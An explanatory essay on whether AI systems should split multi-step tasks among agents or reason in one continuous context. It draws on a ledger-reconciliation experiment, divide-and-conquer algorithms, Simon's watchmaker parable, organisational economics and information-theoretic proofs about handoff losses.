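# Modular decomposition versus integrated reasoning in capable AI systems

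## What it means to reason in small pieces or in one large one

Modular decomposition and integrated reasoning are two ways for an AI system to work through a multi-step problem. Decomposition splits the task into subtasks, solves them separately and combines the results. Integrated reasoning follows one continuous line of thought that can draw on everything seen so far. Developers face this choice when they use a large language model (a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time) on something long, such as a software project or a legal file. Small pieces take little compute and are easy to check, but information can be lost when one piece passes its work to the next. Researchers on both sides have published theorems, and they disagree about how often that tradeoff is worth making.

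### One ledger, two ways of working

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a language model work out the correct balance after each of a hundred transactions in a ledger. The account opens at 50,000. Deposits, withdrawals and holds (which set an amount aside) state their own amounts. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so an error in the balance makes the fee wrong too. A release returns the money from a hold made three to twelve entries earlier, and a reversal undoes a deposit or withdrawal, also three to twelve entries back. Both give only the earlier entry's identification number, so the model has to get the amount from elsewhere.

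One way to do the job is to give all of it to a single agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent as typically just a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Here each turn of the loop brings one transaction, which adds about 400 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Every transaction stays in the agent's context, the text available to the model when it produces its next output. By the hundredth entry the context contains about 40,000 tokens, and when a release refers to a hold from entry 91, the agent can still look up the amount.

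A model can write out intermediate reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it answers. A thinking budget limits how many tokens a system may spend on that reasoning, and researchers define this limit differently. Anchan and Sen allow 512 tokens for each transaction, including the answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set one total for a whole question and count only the intermediate reasoning.

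The other way to reconcile the ledger is with a chain of agents. The first agent handles five transactions, writes a note of about 300 tokens and stops. The next starts in a fresh context with the task statement and the note, and handles the next five. The chunk size, meaning the number of reasoning steps done in one piece before the work moves on, is five. A handoff is the point where one agent passes its note to the next. A hundred transactions take twenty agents and nineteen handoffs, and no agent has much more than 2,500 tokens in its context.

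Anchan and Sen require the note to include the balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of the last twelve transactions. Since no entry refers back more than twelve transactions, a correct note contains everything the next agent could need. But the agents must copy the figures correctly from one note to the next. If entry 17 reverses a deposit from entry 5, the amount passes through three notes, and if any of those notes omits it, the agent at entry 17 cannot recover it.

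The two systems differ in how much of the earlier work each model call receives as input. They make nearly the same number of calls, one per transaction, plus a few more in the chain for its notes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) accordingly define a single-agent system as one reasoning loop controlled by one model, however many tools it uses and however often it reviews its own work. A multi-agent system has several agents that exchange messages, and *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) adds that each agent may keep its own context, objectives and tools.

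### Three levels at which the choice arises

The ledger shows this choice between separate agents, but it also exists inside a single chain of thought. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls ordinary chain of thought an implicit decomposition, because the model works through steps without first naming them as subproblems. But all the earlier steps remain in context, so there is no handoff and the reasoning is still integrated.

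*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) splits the chain of reasoning itself into chunks. The model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. Then the surrounding program clears the context and restarts the model with the original question, the first hundred or so tokens of its reasoning (which may hold a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. Each later chunk adds at most 4,000 new tokens, so five chunks allow up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning. There is no second agent and no separate summary step. During training, the model learns to put whatever it will need near the end of a chunk.

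A third version of the question is whether different parts of a trained network do different jobs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses specialisation that arises in training without anyone designing it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for specialisation in patterns of activity across many neurons.

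A system can be integrated at one of these levels and modular at another, so whether it counts as modular depends on the level. The twenty agents in the ledger chain run the same network as the single agent, so any modules inside that network are present in both setups. Each of the twenty also reasons without a break over its own five transactions. By contrast, the system of Aghajohari and colleagues is a single agent whose chain of thought is split into pieces.

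Reasoning can be divided by the software around a model or by the model's training. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model from its harness, the software that assembles the context, supplies the tools and controls when to retry or stop. The harness divides tasks between agents and splits chains of thought into chunks, although Aghajohari and colleagues also train the model to handle the splits. Training produces the modules inside the network. A developer can therefore change the chunk size without changing the model's weights, but can't change the internal modules without doing so.

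### Splitting a task and repeating it

Several agents may also work on the same piece. If five agents are each given entry 37 of the ledger and the majority answer is used, no agent's job gets smaller. This is redundancy rather than decomposition, which makes one attempt at each of several pieces. Anthropic treats both as forms of parallelization, using "sectioning" for independent subtasks that run side by side and "voting" for repeated runs of the same task.

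Decomposition works well when the pieces need little information from one another, or when a short note can convey what they need. Redundancy instead relies on the attempts failing in different places. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake, in which case a vote among them returns that mistake.

"Multi-agent" covers both, often within one study. Tran and Kiela compare a single agent with five designs:

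| Design | What the workers do | Decomposition or redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Solve ordered steps from a planner's list, passing messages forward | Decomposition |
| Subtask-parallel | Solve roughly independent subtasks at the same time | Decomposition |
| Parallel roles | Two try the whole question, one extracts facts, one looks for pitfalls | Some of each |
| Debate | Two answer the whole question, then criticise each other | Redundancy, with messages |
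| Ensemble | All answer the whole question, and a judge picks one answer | Redundancy |

A result about the ensemble tells us very little about the sequential design, and an average across the five would have no clear meaning. Some systems deliberately combine the ensemble and sequential designs. Anchan and Sen describe one by Meyerson and colleagues that splits the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, into a million single moves and votes on each one.

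The literature sometimes groups methods that divide a task with methods that repeat the whole task. Yang and colleagues classify self-consistency, which samples several complete chains of thought and keeps the most frequent answer, as "parallel" alongside Branch-Solve-Merge, which divides a task into subproblems and joins the partial solutions. This grouping is reasonable in a survey of how reasoning paths are laid out, but only Branch-Solve-Merge divides the task. The distinction matters more for a theorem by Tang and colleagues, in which the advantage of several agents over one grows with the number of steps. According to Anchan and Sen, other writers often cite it in favour of decomposition. Yet in its set-up every agent answers every step, no agent hands work to another, and a selector picks out the right answer (with some fixed reliability) when any agent has it. Anchan and Sen conclude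 that the theorem is about redundancy and leaves out the resources used by the extra attempts. That seems right, since no agent is given a smaller task than a single agent would have.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) also distinguishes more thinking, a longer run of reasoning by one agent. It classifies systems by what each model call reads. A thread is a sequence of calls that read only the task and the thread's own earlier output. Independent threads combined by a vote count as more samples, a single long thread counts as more thinking, and a system has "more agents" only when some call reads another thread's output. Taken literally, this makes the ledger chain one thread, because each agent reads only the task and what its predecessors wrote. The scheme is therefore good at distinguishing communication from repetition, but it was not designed to capture chunk size.

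### Why the choice is one of degree

A designer can also choose a chunk size between the two extremes. If a task has *L* steps and each agent takes a chunk of *m* steps, the number of handoffs is *L*/*m*, rounded up, minus one. For the hundred-entry ledger, a chunk size of 1 means 99 handoffs, a chunk size of 20 means four, and a chunk size of 100 means none, because a single agent does the whole task.

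Handoffs also vary in how much information they pass on. Anchan and Sen test notes limited to 100, 300 and 900 tokens. In the Towers of Hanoi system, each step passes on the position of every disk, which is all the next step needs to continue the puzzle, so even repeated handoffs lose almost nothing. Most tasks have no description this compact and complete. The ledger's designers knew that no entry reaches back more than twelve places, so they could write the rule for the note to fit. But an agent halfway through debugging a large program has to guess which of its observations will matter later.

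Systems that look like a single agent often fall between modular and integrated reasoning. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists limits of up to a million tokens, enough for roughly 2,500 ledger entries. For conversations that approach the limit, it recommends compaction, in which the server summarises the earlier parts so that the conversation can continue. The user still deals with one agent, but that agent has handed off the task to itself. In Anchan and Sen's model, an agent that resets its context this way has already decomposed its task, whether or not a second agent is involved. A milder loss occurs on some older Claude models, where the interface by default drops the thinking from previous turns and keeps the replies.

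Some tasks are easier to divide into independent parts than others. Ought's primer *Factored Cognition* defines its subject as dividing a sophisticated task into many small and "mostly independent" ones. The word "mostly" matters because some of the smaller tasks may need the results of others. The ledger is a chain because each agent needs the balance from the one before. Ten separate ledgers would be ten independent tasks, so ten agents could do them at once.

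### What each side expects to gain

People who favour small pieces usually argue first that they need less computation. A standard language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so the computation for one long chain of thought grows with the square of its length. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that with chunks of fixed size it grows only in proportion to the length. The ledger example is similar. The single agent rereads its growing context at every transaction, which takes about two million tokens over a hundred entries, compared with about 200,000 for the chain.

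They also expect fewer mistakes at each step. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and Anchan and Sen call the resulting loss of reliability the attention tax. Starting a step with a fresh context avoids most of that loss. A person or a program can also check the work at each boundary, and Ought gives easier supervision of the reasoning as the main reason to factor a task. When the pieces are independent, they can run in parallel to save time, and Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) adds that different engineers can then improve different agents without interfering with one another's work.

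The main argument for integrated reasoning is that it keeps information that can be lost between agents. Kim and colleagues describe a single agent as having one memory stream, so every step has access to the full history, whereas several agents must compress what they know into messages. The handoff tax is the reliability lost when a message leaves out something that a later step needed. An integrated reasoner can also return to earlier entries. If entry 60 shows that entry 12 was wrong, the single agent still has entry 12, but the chain's twelfth agent does not. The dispute is therefore largely about which tax is larger, on which tasks and at what length. Anchan and Sen turn that comparison into a formula and test its predictions on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 entries.

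### Kinds of evidence

General arguments from algorithm design, the record of reductionism in science or the way firms divide labour can show that a mechanism exists, but not that its effect is large in language models. Proofs about idealised models establish what follows from their premises, so the remaining disagreement is about the premises. Tran and Kiela's argument for the single agent, for example, assumes at first that the agent makes perfect use of its context, which believers in an attention tax deny.

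Controlled experiments can test such premises, provided that the systems being compared get the same resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to track: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six. In the ledger experiment, both systems have the same allowance per transaction, but the chain uses extra tokens on notes while the single agent reads ten times as much text. To deal with such differences, *PACE* credits a gain to communication between agents only if the system beats a non-communicating one that used at least as much of the resources in question. It rules out such a gain if a non-communicating system did as well with no more of those resources. Many published comparisons set a team of agents against a single quick answer from one model, so they cannot show whether the agents' cooperation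 had any effect.

Studies of people and of trained networks provide another kind of evidence, showing how evolution, habit or training has divided the work of thinking. This makes a division plausible but doesn't establish that it is the best one for an engineer to copy. Reports from developers cover real tasks at a scale that few laboratories match, but Zhu and Cai note that first-party accounts typically lack independent replication and a complete count of the attempts. Anthropic, for instance, bases its advice on work with dozens of teams and recommends trying a single agent first. The guidance gives no success rates, so readers can learn from it what experienced builders do, but not how much difference it makes.

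## Arguments from algorithms, reductionism and organisations

Algorithm designers can often calculate exactly whether splitting a problem saves work. A divide-and-conquer algorithm breaks a problem of size *n* into smaller problems of the same kind, solves those by the same method and combines the answers. If it makes *a* pieces of size *n*/*b*, and the splitting and combining take *f*(*n*) steps, the total number of steps is

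*T*(*n*) = *a* *T*(*n*/*b*) + *f*(*n*)

The algorithm keeps splitting until the pieces have size one. By then there are *n^c* of them, where *c* is the exponent for which *b^c* = *a*. The total depends on how fast the combining work grows compared with that number, and textbooks distinguish three cases under the name of the master theorem:

| Growth of the combining work *f*(*n*) | Total work | Example |
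|---|---|---|
| Slower than *n^c*, by some power of *n* | Proportional to *n^c* | Karatsuba multiplication |
| The same as *n^c* | Proportional to *n^c* log *n* | Merge sort |
| Faster than *n^c*, by some power of *n* | Proportional to *f*(*n*) | Relating every item to every other |

(The last case also requires the combining work to shrink by a constant factor from one level of splitting to the next.)

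### The saving is in the combining

Merge sort puts a list of names in order by halving it, sorting each half the same way and merging the two. Because both halves are already in order, the earliest name left is always at the front of one of them. One comparison finds it, so merging 1,024 names takes at most 1,023 comparisons. The two merges that produced the halves take at most 1,022 in total, and all ten levels of merging take at most 9,217, or about 10,000 by the rough formula *n* log₂ *n*. Comparing every name with every other would take 523,776 comparisons.

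Most of those half a million comparisons are unnecessary because a name that comes before the front name of the other sorted half also comes before every other name in that half. One comparison can therefore settle hundreds of pairs. This makes a sorted half an ideal handoff, since it contains everything needed for the next step in a form that is easy to use.

Without such a shortcut, splitting a multiplication into smaller ones saves no work. A University of Waterloo handout on fast multiplication starts from the method children learn, in which the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits. If we cut each number into a high half and a low half, we need four smaller products. For 47 × 36, these are 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, *c* is 2, so the work still grows with the square of the length. For two 1,024-digit numbers, ten rounds of halving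 lead to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 single-digit products, the same number as the school method needs (1,024 × 1,024).

Anatoly Karatsuba noticed that we need only the sum of the two middle products, not each one separately. To get that sum, we calculate (4 + 7) × (3 + 6) = 99 and subtract the two products we already need, which gives 99 − 12 − 42 = 45. So 47 × 36 = 1,200 + 450 + 42 = 1,692. Three half-size products replace four, *c* falls to about 1.585, and the 1,024-digit multiplication needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 single-digit products plus some extra additions. The pieces are still half the size of the original, so the whole saving comes from a better way of combining them.

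Volker Strassen found a similar trick for matrices (grids of numbers) in 1969. Multiplying two matrices by splitting each into four blocks ordinarily takes eight smaller products, but Strassen did it with seven. Repeating this at each smaller size cuts the number of products for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns from 1,073,741,824 to 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

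These examples support decomposition, but each depended on someone finding a way to combine partial answers that took less work than solving the original problem. The same condition applies to multi-agent systems. A designer who divides a legal file among ten agents still has to find an efficient way to combine their answers, equivalent to the subtraction step in Karatsuba's algorithm.

### The fast Fourier transform was not optimal

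The best-known divide-and-conquer algorithm is probably the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965. The discrete Fourier transform expresses a list of *N* samples, such as points in an audio recording, as a mixture of frequencies. Each of the *N* outputs is a weighted sum of all *N* inputs, so computing them one by one takes about *N*² operations. The FFT separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half the same way, and then combines the results, which takes about *N* operations. This is the same recurrence as merge sort, so the total is about *N* log *N* operations. For a million samples, the count drops from a trillion to roughly 20 million.

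For sixty years nobody knew whether this was the best possible. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm that needs only about *N* (log *N*)^(1−ε) steps, with ε equal to 10⁻¹³. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of no practical value for now. The same release lowered the bound for multiplying large integers, which thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, describes as an asymptotic gain with no practical use.

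A much larger improvement followed on 24 November. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains it in terms of linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values already available and size is measured by the number of gates. OpenAI proved that every such circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times *N* √(log *N*) gates, and that *N* (log *N*)^(1/2+ε) gates are enough for any small positive ε. Earlier proofs that *N* log *N* gates were necessary all placed restrictions on the circuit. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, assumed that it never multiplies by a constant larger than one in absolute value. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the new lower bound more shocking than the faster circuit. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*,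 notes that nobody knows whether a constant times *N* √(log *N*) gates would be enough.

The new circuit saves additional work by sharing computation across parts that the FFT keeps separate. The FFT computes its two half-length transforms independently, then combines them. As Maier describes it, the new construction starts from the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, and writes it as a product of many simple operators that can act in any order. The circuit processes many inputs together, with their signs shifted in a suitable pattern. A polynomial then gives the exact result in almost every position, and its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operators. The positions where the polynomial fails are known in advance, and the circuit corrects them by interpolation.

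Matrix multiplication is a smaller example of this. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply a pair of 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. Kasanmascheff notes that in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Treating the 4-by-4 problem as a whole took one fewer product than splitting it twice.

This result is only weak evidence against decomposition. On a list of a million numbers, the new method replaces a factor of roughly 20 with one of about 4.5. Maier puts the further saving at four- or fivefold at most, ignoring constants that may be very large. Cooley and Tukey's split had already saved a factor of about 50,000. On these numbers, a good division provides nearly all of the available gain, and a more integrated method adds a little more but is far harder to find.

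The circuit model also ignores the time spent moving data and accessing memory, which according to Maier dominates the running time of real FFT programs. An argument that counts only operations will therefore tend to overstate the efficiency of any scheme that requires a lot of communication, whether between parts of a processor or between AI agents.

### Cutting up a context

Attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, makes computation grow quadratically with context length. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* describes the standard form, in which the model compares every token with every other. One pass over 100,000 tokens therefore requires 100,000², or ten billion, comparisons, while ten separate chunks of 10,000 tokens require ten times 10,000², or one billion. In general, *k* equal chunks need 1/*k* of the comparisons.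 Models that write text compare each token only with earlier ones, which roughly halves both figures but does not change the ratio.

The nine billion comparisons that chunking removes are those between tokens in different chunks, and restoring them brings the total back to ten billion. Splitting the context in two and then making every comparison between the halves gives the recurrence *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n*/2) + *n*²/2, whose solution is *n*², as it is for multiplication with four products. This is the last row of the table, where the combining work dominates. Chunking saves computation here only by skipping the comparisons between chunks, whereas merge sort skips comparisons whose results it can infer.

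Whether the skipped work matters depends on the task. In Anchan and Sen's ledger, a 10,000-token chunk holds 25 entries, and references point back three to twelve entries. If those distances are evenly spread, the average is 7.5, and about 30 per cent of the references in every chunk after the first point into the previous chunk. Nearly all the dropped comparisons were useless, but a system that passed nothing between chunks would still get almost a third of its releases and reversals wrong.

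A note can repair this with very little extra computation. Adding a 500-token summary to the start of each 10,000-token chunk raises the number of comparisons by about 10 per cent. The extra computation is therefore a weak objection to chunking, and the handoff tax is the serious one.

The quadratic growth in computation is also less fixed than the arithmetic suggests. Attention is only part of the work in a language model, and the remaining layers do the same amount for each token at any length, so splitting up a short context saves little. Verdict reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a lightweight indexer to choose which tokens get full attention, which sharply cuts the cost of processing long inputs and let the company roughly halve its prices. Subquadratic, a Miami company, argues that DeepSeek's indexer is still quadratic because it has to score the whole context for every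 token, and says its own selection step is linear. An outside evaluation by the data firm Appen found near-perfect retrieval at six and twelve million tokens.

*Fast RoPE Attention* (2025) builds on theoretical work showing that the difficulty of computing attention changes sharply when the size of the numbers the model feeds into it passes a threshold proportional to √(log *n*). Below that threshold, an algorithm based on the polynomial method can compute attention in almost linear time, without writing out the full table of comparisons. It gets the effect of relating everything to everything with much less computation.

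If methods like these spread, long contexts will take less computation and the computational argument for small pieces will weaken. The methods would not by themselves reduce the attention tax, which concerns errors. Sparse attention could even make it worse if the indexer leaves out a token that the model needs.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the most influential general argument for building things out of parts. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) contains a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning with orders, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he has to start again after every interruption. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into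 a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but when the phone rings he loses only the work on the current one.

Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let *E_k* be the expected number of operations needed to complete an assembly of *k* parts. To finish, the watchmaker must reach *k* − 1 parts and then add one more without interruption, or else start again. This gives *E_k* = (*E_(k−1)* + 1)/0.99, which works out to

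*E_k* = (0.99^(−*k*) − 1)/0.01

Tempus, with *k* = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million operations per watch. Hora, with *k* = 10, needs about 10.6 operations per assembly, or about 1,170 for the 111 assemblies in a watch. Hora is roughly 2,000 times faster.

Simon's own estimate was that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to assemble a watch. He got this by multiplying three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each one Tempus completes, an interruption loses Tempus about 100 parts' work on average and Hora about five, and Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. But this counts only five operations for each of Hora's attempts, when nine in ten run to the full ten. Correcting it halves Hora's advantage to about 2,000, which is still enormous.

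The exact formula also shows that smaller subassemblies aren't always better, even in the parable. If Hora joined everything in pairs, there would be 999 joins and each watch would take about 2,030 operations, because joining units also takes work. Subassemblies of 100 parts would take about 1,740, because each interruption would destroy more work. Ten parts is close to the best size for this interruption rate. Fewer interruptions would favour larger subassemblies, just as a more reliable model would favour larger pieces of a task.

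The watchmaker parable applies to an AI system only if something checks each piece of the work. A watchmaker can see that an assembly has fallen apart, but an agent that makes a mistake in step 340 often doesn't detect it. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99 per cent of the time, a flawless run happens about 43 times in a million. Dividing the run into 100 pieces of ten steps doesn't change those odds, because every piece still has to be right. With a perfect check after every ten steps and a retry after each failure, the task takes about 1,106 steps on average, compared with about 23 million if the only check comes at the end. For this reason, some systems use voting on each small step.

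Simon illustrates the same point with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, that average falls to 500. The problem becomes easy because there is a reliable signal about each part on its own. Software with good tests has something close to such a signal, but an essay or a research strategy usually doesn't.

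### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon argued that so much of nature consists of parts within parts, such as cells within organs, because evolution, like Hora, gets further when there are stable intermediate forms. He called the resulting structure nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible.

His illustration is a building with well-insulated outer walls, fairly well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon even out, while differences between rooms last much longer. Each room's temperature therefore changes almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends only on the average temperature of its neighbours. Anyone predicting the temperature of a neighbouring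 room can ignore the individual cubicles.

That second property amounts to a theory of when a handoff can be short. If the rest of a task depends on a piece only through some aggregate, a note containing the aggregate is enough. In the ledger, a later fee depends on earlier transactions only through the current balance. A reversal, however, requires the amount of one particular earlier transaction, which can't be recovered from a total.

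Simon said that someone can be a reductionist in principle and still be a "pragmatic holist", because working out the whole system is not trivial even when its parts are understood. He didn't treat the success of analysis in science as proof that the world always divides neatly, and he suggested that we may largely fail to observe or understand any complex systems that have no hierarchy of parts. This is a problem for arguments from the record of reductionism, because scientists have mostly solved the problems that could be broken into parts, and those fill the textbooks. The record is strong evidence that decomposition works very well on many important problems, but much weaker evidence about whether it will work on an arbitrary new task.

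### What a module should hide

Near-decomposability describes a finished system, whereas David Parnas, a software engineer, asked how a designer should choose the parts. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a small program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

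The obvious design has one module for each stage of the work: input, shifting, sorting and output. These modules all share the same data in memory and depend on how it is stored, so packing the characters differently means changing almost every module. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision behind a small set of functions that the others may call. Only one module depends on how the lines are stored, so a change in storage affects that module alone. Parnas advised designers to begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one a module that hides it. He thought it was almost always wrong to start from a flowchart of the processing steps.

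In many multi-agent designs, a planner writes an ordered list of steps and gives each to a different worker, which is the kind of division Parnas warned against. Each worker needs to know most of what the previous workers found, just as the modules in his first design all needed to know the storage format. Under his approach, one agent might handle everything to do with a program's database, from design to repairs, and answer the other agents' questions about it. Parnas acknowledged that his second design switches constantly between modules, and that a straightforward implementation could run much more slowly than the first. For agents, each switch would be a message that one model call writes and another reads.

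A later proposal, made on an AI alignment forum in a discussion of Ought's factored cognition, measures the quality of a decomposition by how much complexity it hides. Solving a subproblem and simply thinking about a problem for an hour both teach you something, and the proposed difference is the length of what has to be passed on. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour picks up many half-connected insights that no short message could convey, whereas one who asks how good a particular bishop move is may need to report only that it's terrible.

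The forum post illustrates the benefit with a software project of 900,000 lines. If a programmer can write a 50-line procedure in an hour, the project should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 programmers working 30 hours a week. The post's guess is that this is too optimistic by a factor of at least 20, because every piece of code gets harder to write as the project around it grows. But if the project divides into three parts of 300,000 lines with narrow interfaces between them, each team's job is only slightly harder than a separate 300,000-line project. Tripling the size from 300,000 to 900,000 lines then takes roughly three times the work.

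A reader objected in the comments that a way of splitting a problem should be judged by the total work needed to solve it that way, not by whether the subproblems have short answers. The total includes writing the inputs and any work that different subproblems repeat. For example, if the task is to apply a long calculation *f* to two inputs, *a* and *b*, and then compare the resulting strings digit by digit, computing *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) separately is clearly sensible. Both outputs are very long, but combining them is trivial. The reader also argued that an AI system that thinks for an hour, writes down everything it has worked out and passes that to another system has divided the problem into subproblems, though probably inefficiently.

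The proposal's author offered a partial answer to this objection. The final result in this example is as long as the intermediate ones, so one subproblem could instead produce the first half of the final string and another the second half, making each answer half as long. Whether that is an improvement depends on *f*, as the author acknowledged. If the first half of *f*(*a*) can't be found without computing all of it, both subproblems do the entire calculation, which doubles the total computation.

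The reader's test seems better. It uses the same recurrence, but *f*(*n*) includes the work of writing instructions as well as merging answers, and overlapping work makes each piece larger than its fair share. A long answer is still a useful warning sign, especially for language models, given the attention tax. But a long output in a regular format may be much easier to use than a short one that leaves the recipient guessing.

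### Firms and the division of labour

Economists have studied a similar tradeoff in firms. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), consider a team that divides a set of tasks among *n* members. In a larger team each person has fewer tasks, can spend longer learning each one, and so becomes better at it. But a larger team is also harder to coordinate. Members may shirk or misunderstand one another, and one who controls an essential step can hold up the rest. If *B*(*n*) is output per member before coordination costs and *C*(*n*) is the cost of coordination per member, the best size is the one at which

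*B*′(*n*) = *C*′(*n*)

A team reaches its best size when another member would add as much to the cost of coordination as to the benefit of specialising. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour, but Becker and Murphy thought that coordination costs more often set the limit. The best size can be very sensitive to those costs. If the benefit grows with the square root of *n* and the cost in proportion to *n*, halving the cost of coordination quadruples the best team size.

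Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994) applies the idea to handling information. People get faster at processing a type of information they handle often, which is a reason to divide incoming material by type. But someone then has to combine the results, and reading a colleague's report takes time that could have gone into processing new material. Further specialisation is worthwhile as long as the processing time it saves exceeds the communication time it adds. The volume of work also matters, because people get little practice with types of information that rarely arrive.

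Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why firms have layers of experts. Learning to solve each kind of problem is costly, so firms save money when production workers learn the common ones and pass the rare ones up to a specialist. The specialist spends time on every question, including those they can't answer. Suppose that workers pass on 10 per cent of their problems and that answering one takes a tenth of the time a worker needs for a unit of production. A single specialist can then serve 100 workers. A worker should learn another type of problem if doing so costs less than the specialist time it is likely to save. Workers therefore learn less and ask more when communication becomes quicker, and do the opposite when learning becomes less costly.

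### Where the comparison with copies of one model fails

The benefit in all of these models comes from people knowing different things or improving with practice. Copies of one language model start with identical knowledge, and handling a thousand invoices doesn't improve their weights. Copies that a developer labels "lawyer" and "accountant" both have whatever knowledge of law and accounting the model has learned. To the extent that *B*(*n*) depends on learning a trade, it doesn't rise with *n*, and the best team for such a task would have one member.

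An agent can still become something like a specialist through its context. If it has just read 50,000 tokens of documentation, it knows things that a fresh copy could learn only by reading them too. It makes sense to send questions about the documentation to the agent that has already read it, much as Garicano's workers send rare problems to the expert. This advantage lasts only as long as the context does. A short context may also make an agent more accurate, which would give *B*(*n*) a different source from the one Becker and Murphy had in mind. Anchan and Sen's formula for the best chunk size, derived in a later section, balances this gain in accuracy against losses at handoffs.

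Garicano's model fits better when the agents are different AI models, with a cheap one handling routine cases and an expensive one handling the rest. But it assumes that workers recognise the problems they can't solve. If the cheap model confidently gives a wrong answer, the question never reaches the expensive one.

Coordination costs also differ between copies of a model and human workers. Copies don't bargain over wages or threaten to leave, so some of the costs Becker and Murphy include in *C*(*n*) probably shrink. Misunderstandings still add to the cost, and a copy that reviews another's work may share its blind spots, unlike a colleague from another department.

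A developer can duplicate an agent together with its entire context, which an employer can't do with an employee. Ten copies can therefore begin separate jobs remembering everything the original had read. Nothing is lost at that handoff, although each copy then carries the full context and any strain it puts on the copy's attention. Combining their work is harder, because after an hour the copies have ten different histories, and someone must either read all ten or rely on summaries.

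The argument that dividing work saves time still holds almost entirely, because it doesn't depend on specialisation. Roy Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) studies identical processors adding up a list of numbers. One processor needs 1,024 steps to add 1,024 numbers. Thirty-two processors can each add 32 numbers and then merge their totals in five rounds of pairs, finishing in 37 steps. With 512 processors the job still takes 11 steps, so using sixteen times as many processors makes it only a little over three times as fast. Addition is also close to the best case for dividing work, because each processor's whole result is a single number.

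## Proofs about what splitting loses and what length gains

Each of Radner's processors passes on the sum of its batch of numbers, which is all the grand total requires. But messages between language models usually leave out something that could matter. Several groups have proved theorems about how much this reduces accuracy, and about what a system gains from repeated attempts or longer reasoning.

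### A message can't add information

Tran and Kiela base their case for single agents on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the message passed on in a multi-agent system. They assume that *M* depends only on *C*, perhaps with some added randomness, so that *M* = *g*(*C*). The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The inequality is

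*I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*)

Tran and Kiela use a simulation argument to get from information to accuracy. Suppose the second agent in a chain has a method for working out the answer from a note. An agent with the full context can write the same note, ignore everything else and apply the same method, and it will be right exactly as often. It can copy any such method and may have better ones, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the second agent's. In the ledger, the single agent at entry 61 could write out the note that the chain's thirteenth agent receives and continue from there.

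This proof compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*. But a real model may not make the best use of either, and it may do worse with 40,000 tokens than with 300. Tran and Kiela assume "perfect context utilization", but they also work out what happens without it. Let *C̃* be the degraded version of the context that the agent effectively uses. Both *C̃* and *M* are derived from *C*, so neither can contain more information about *Y* than *C* does. But neither is derived from the other, so the inequality doesn't determine which of them contains more.

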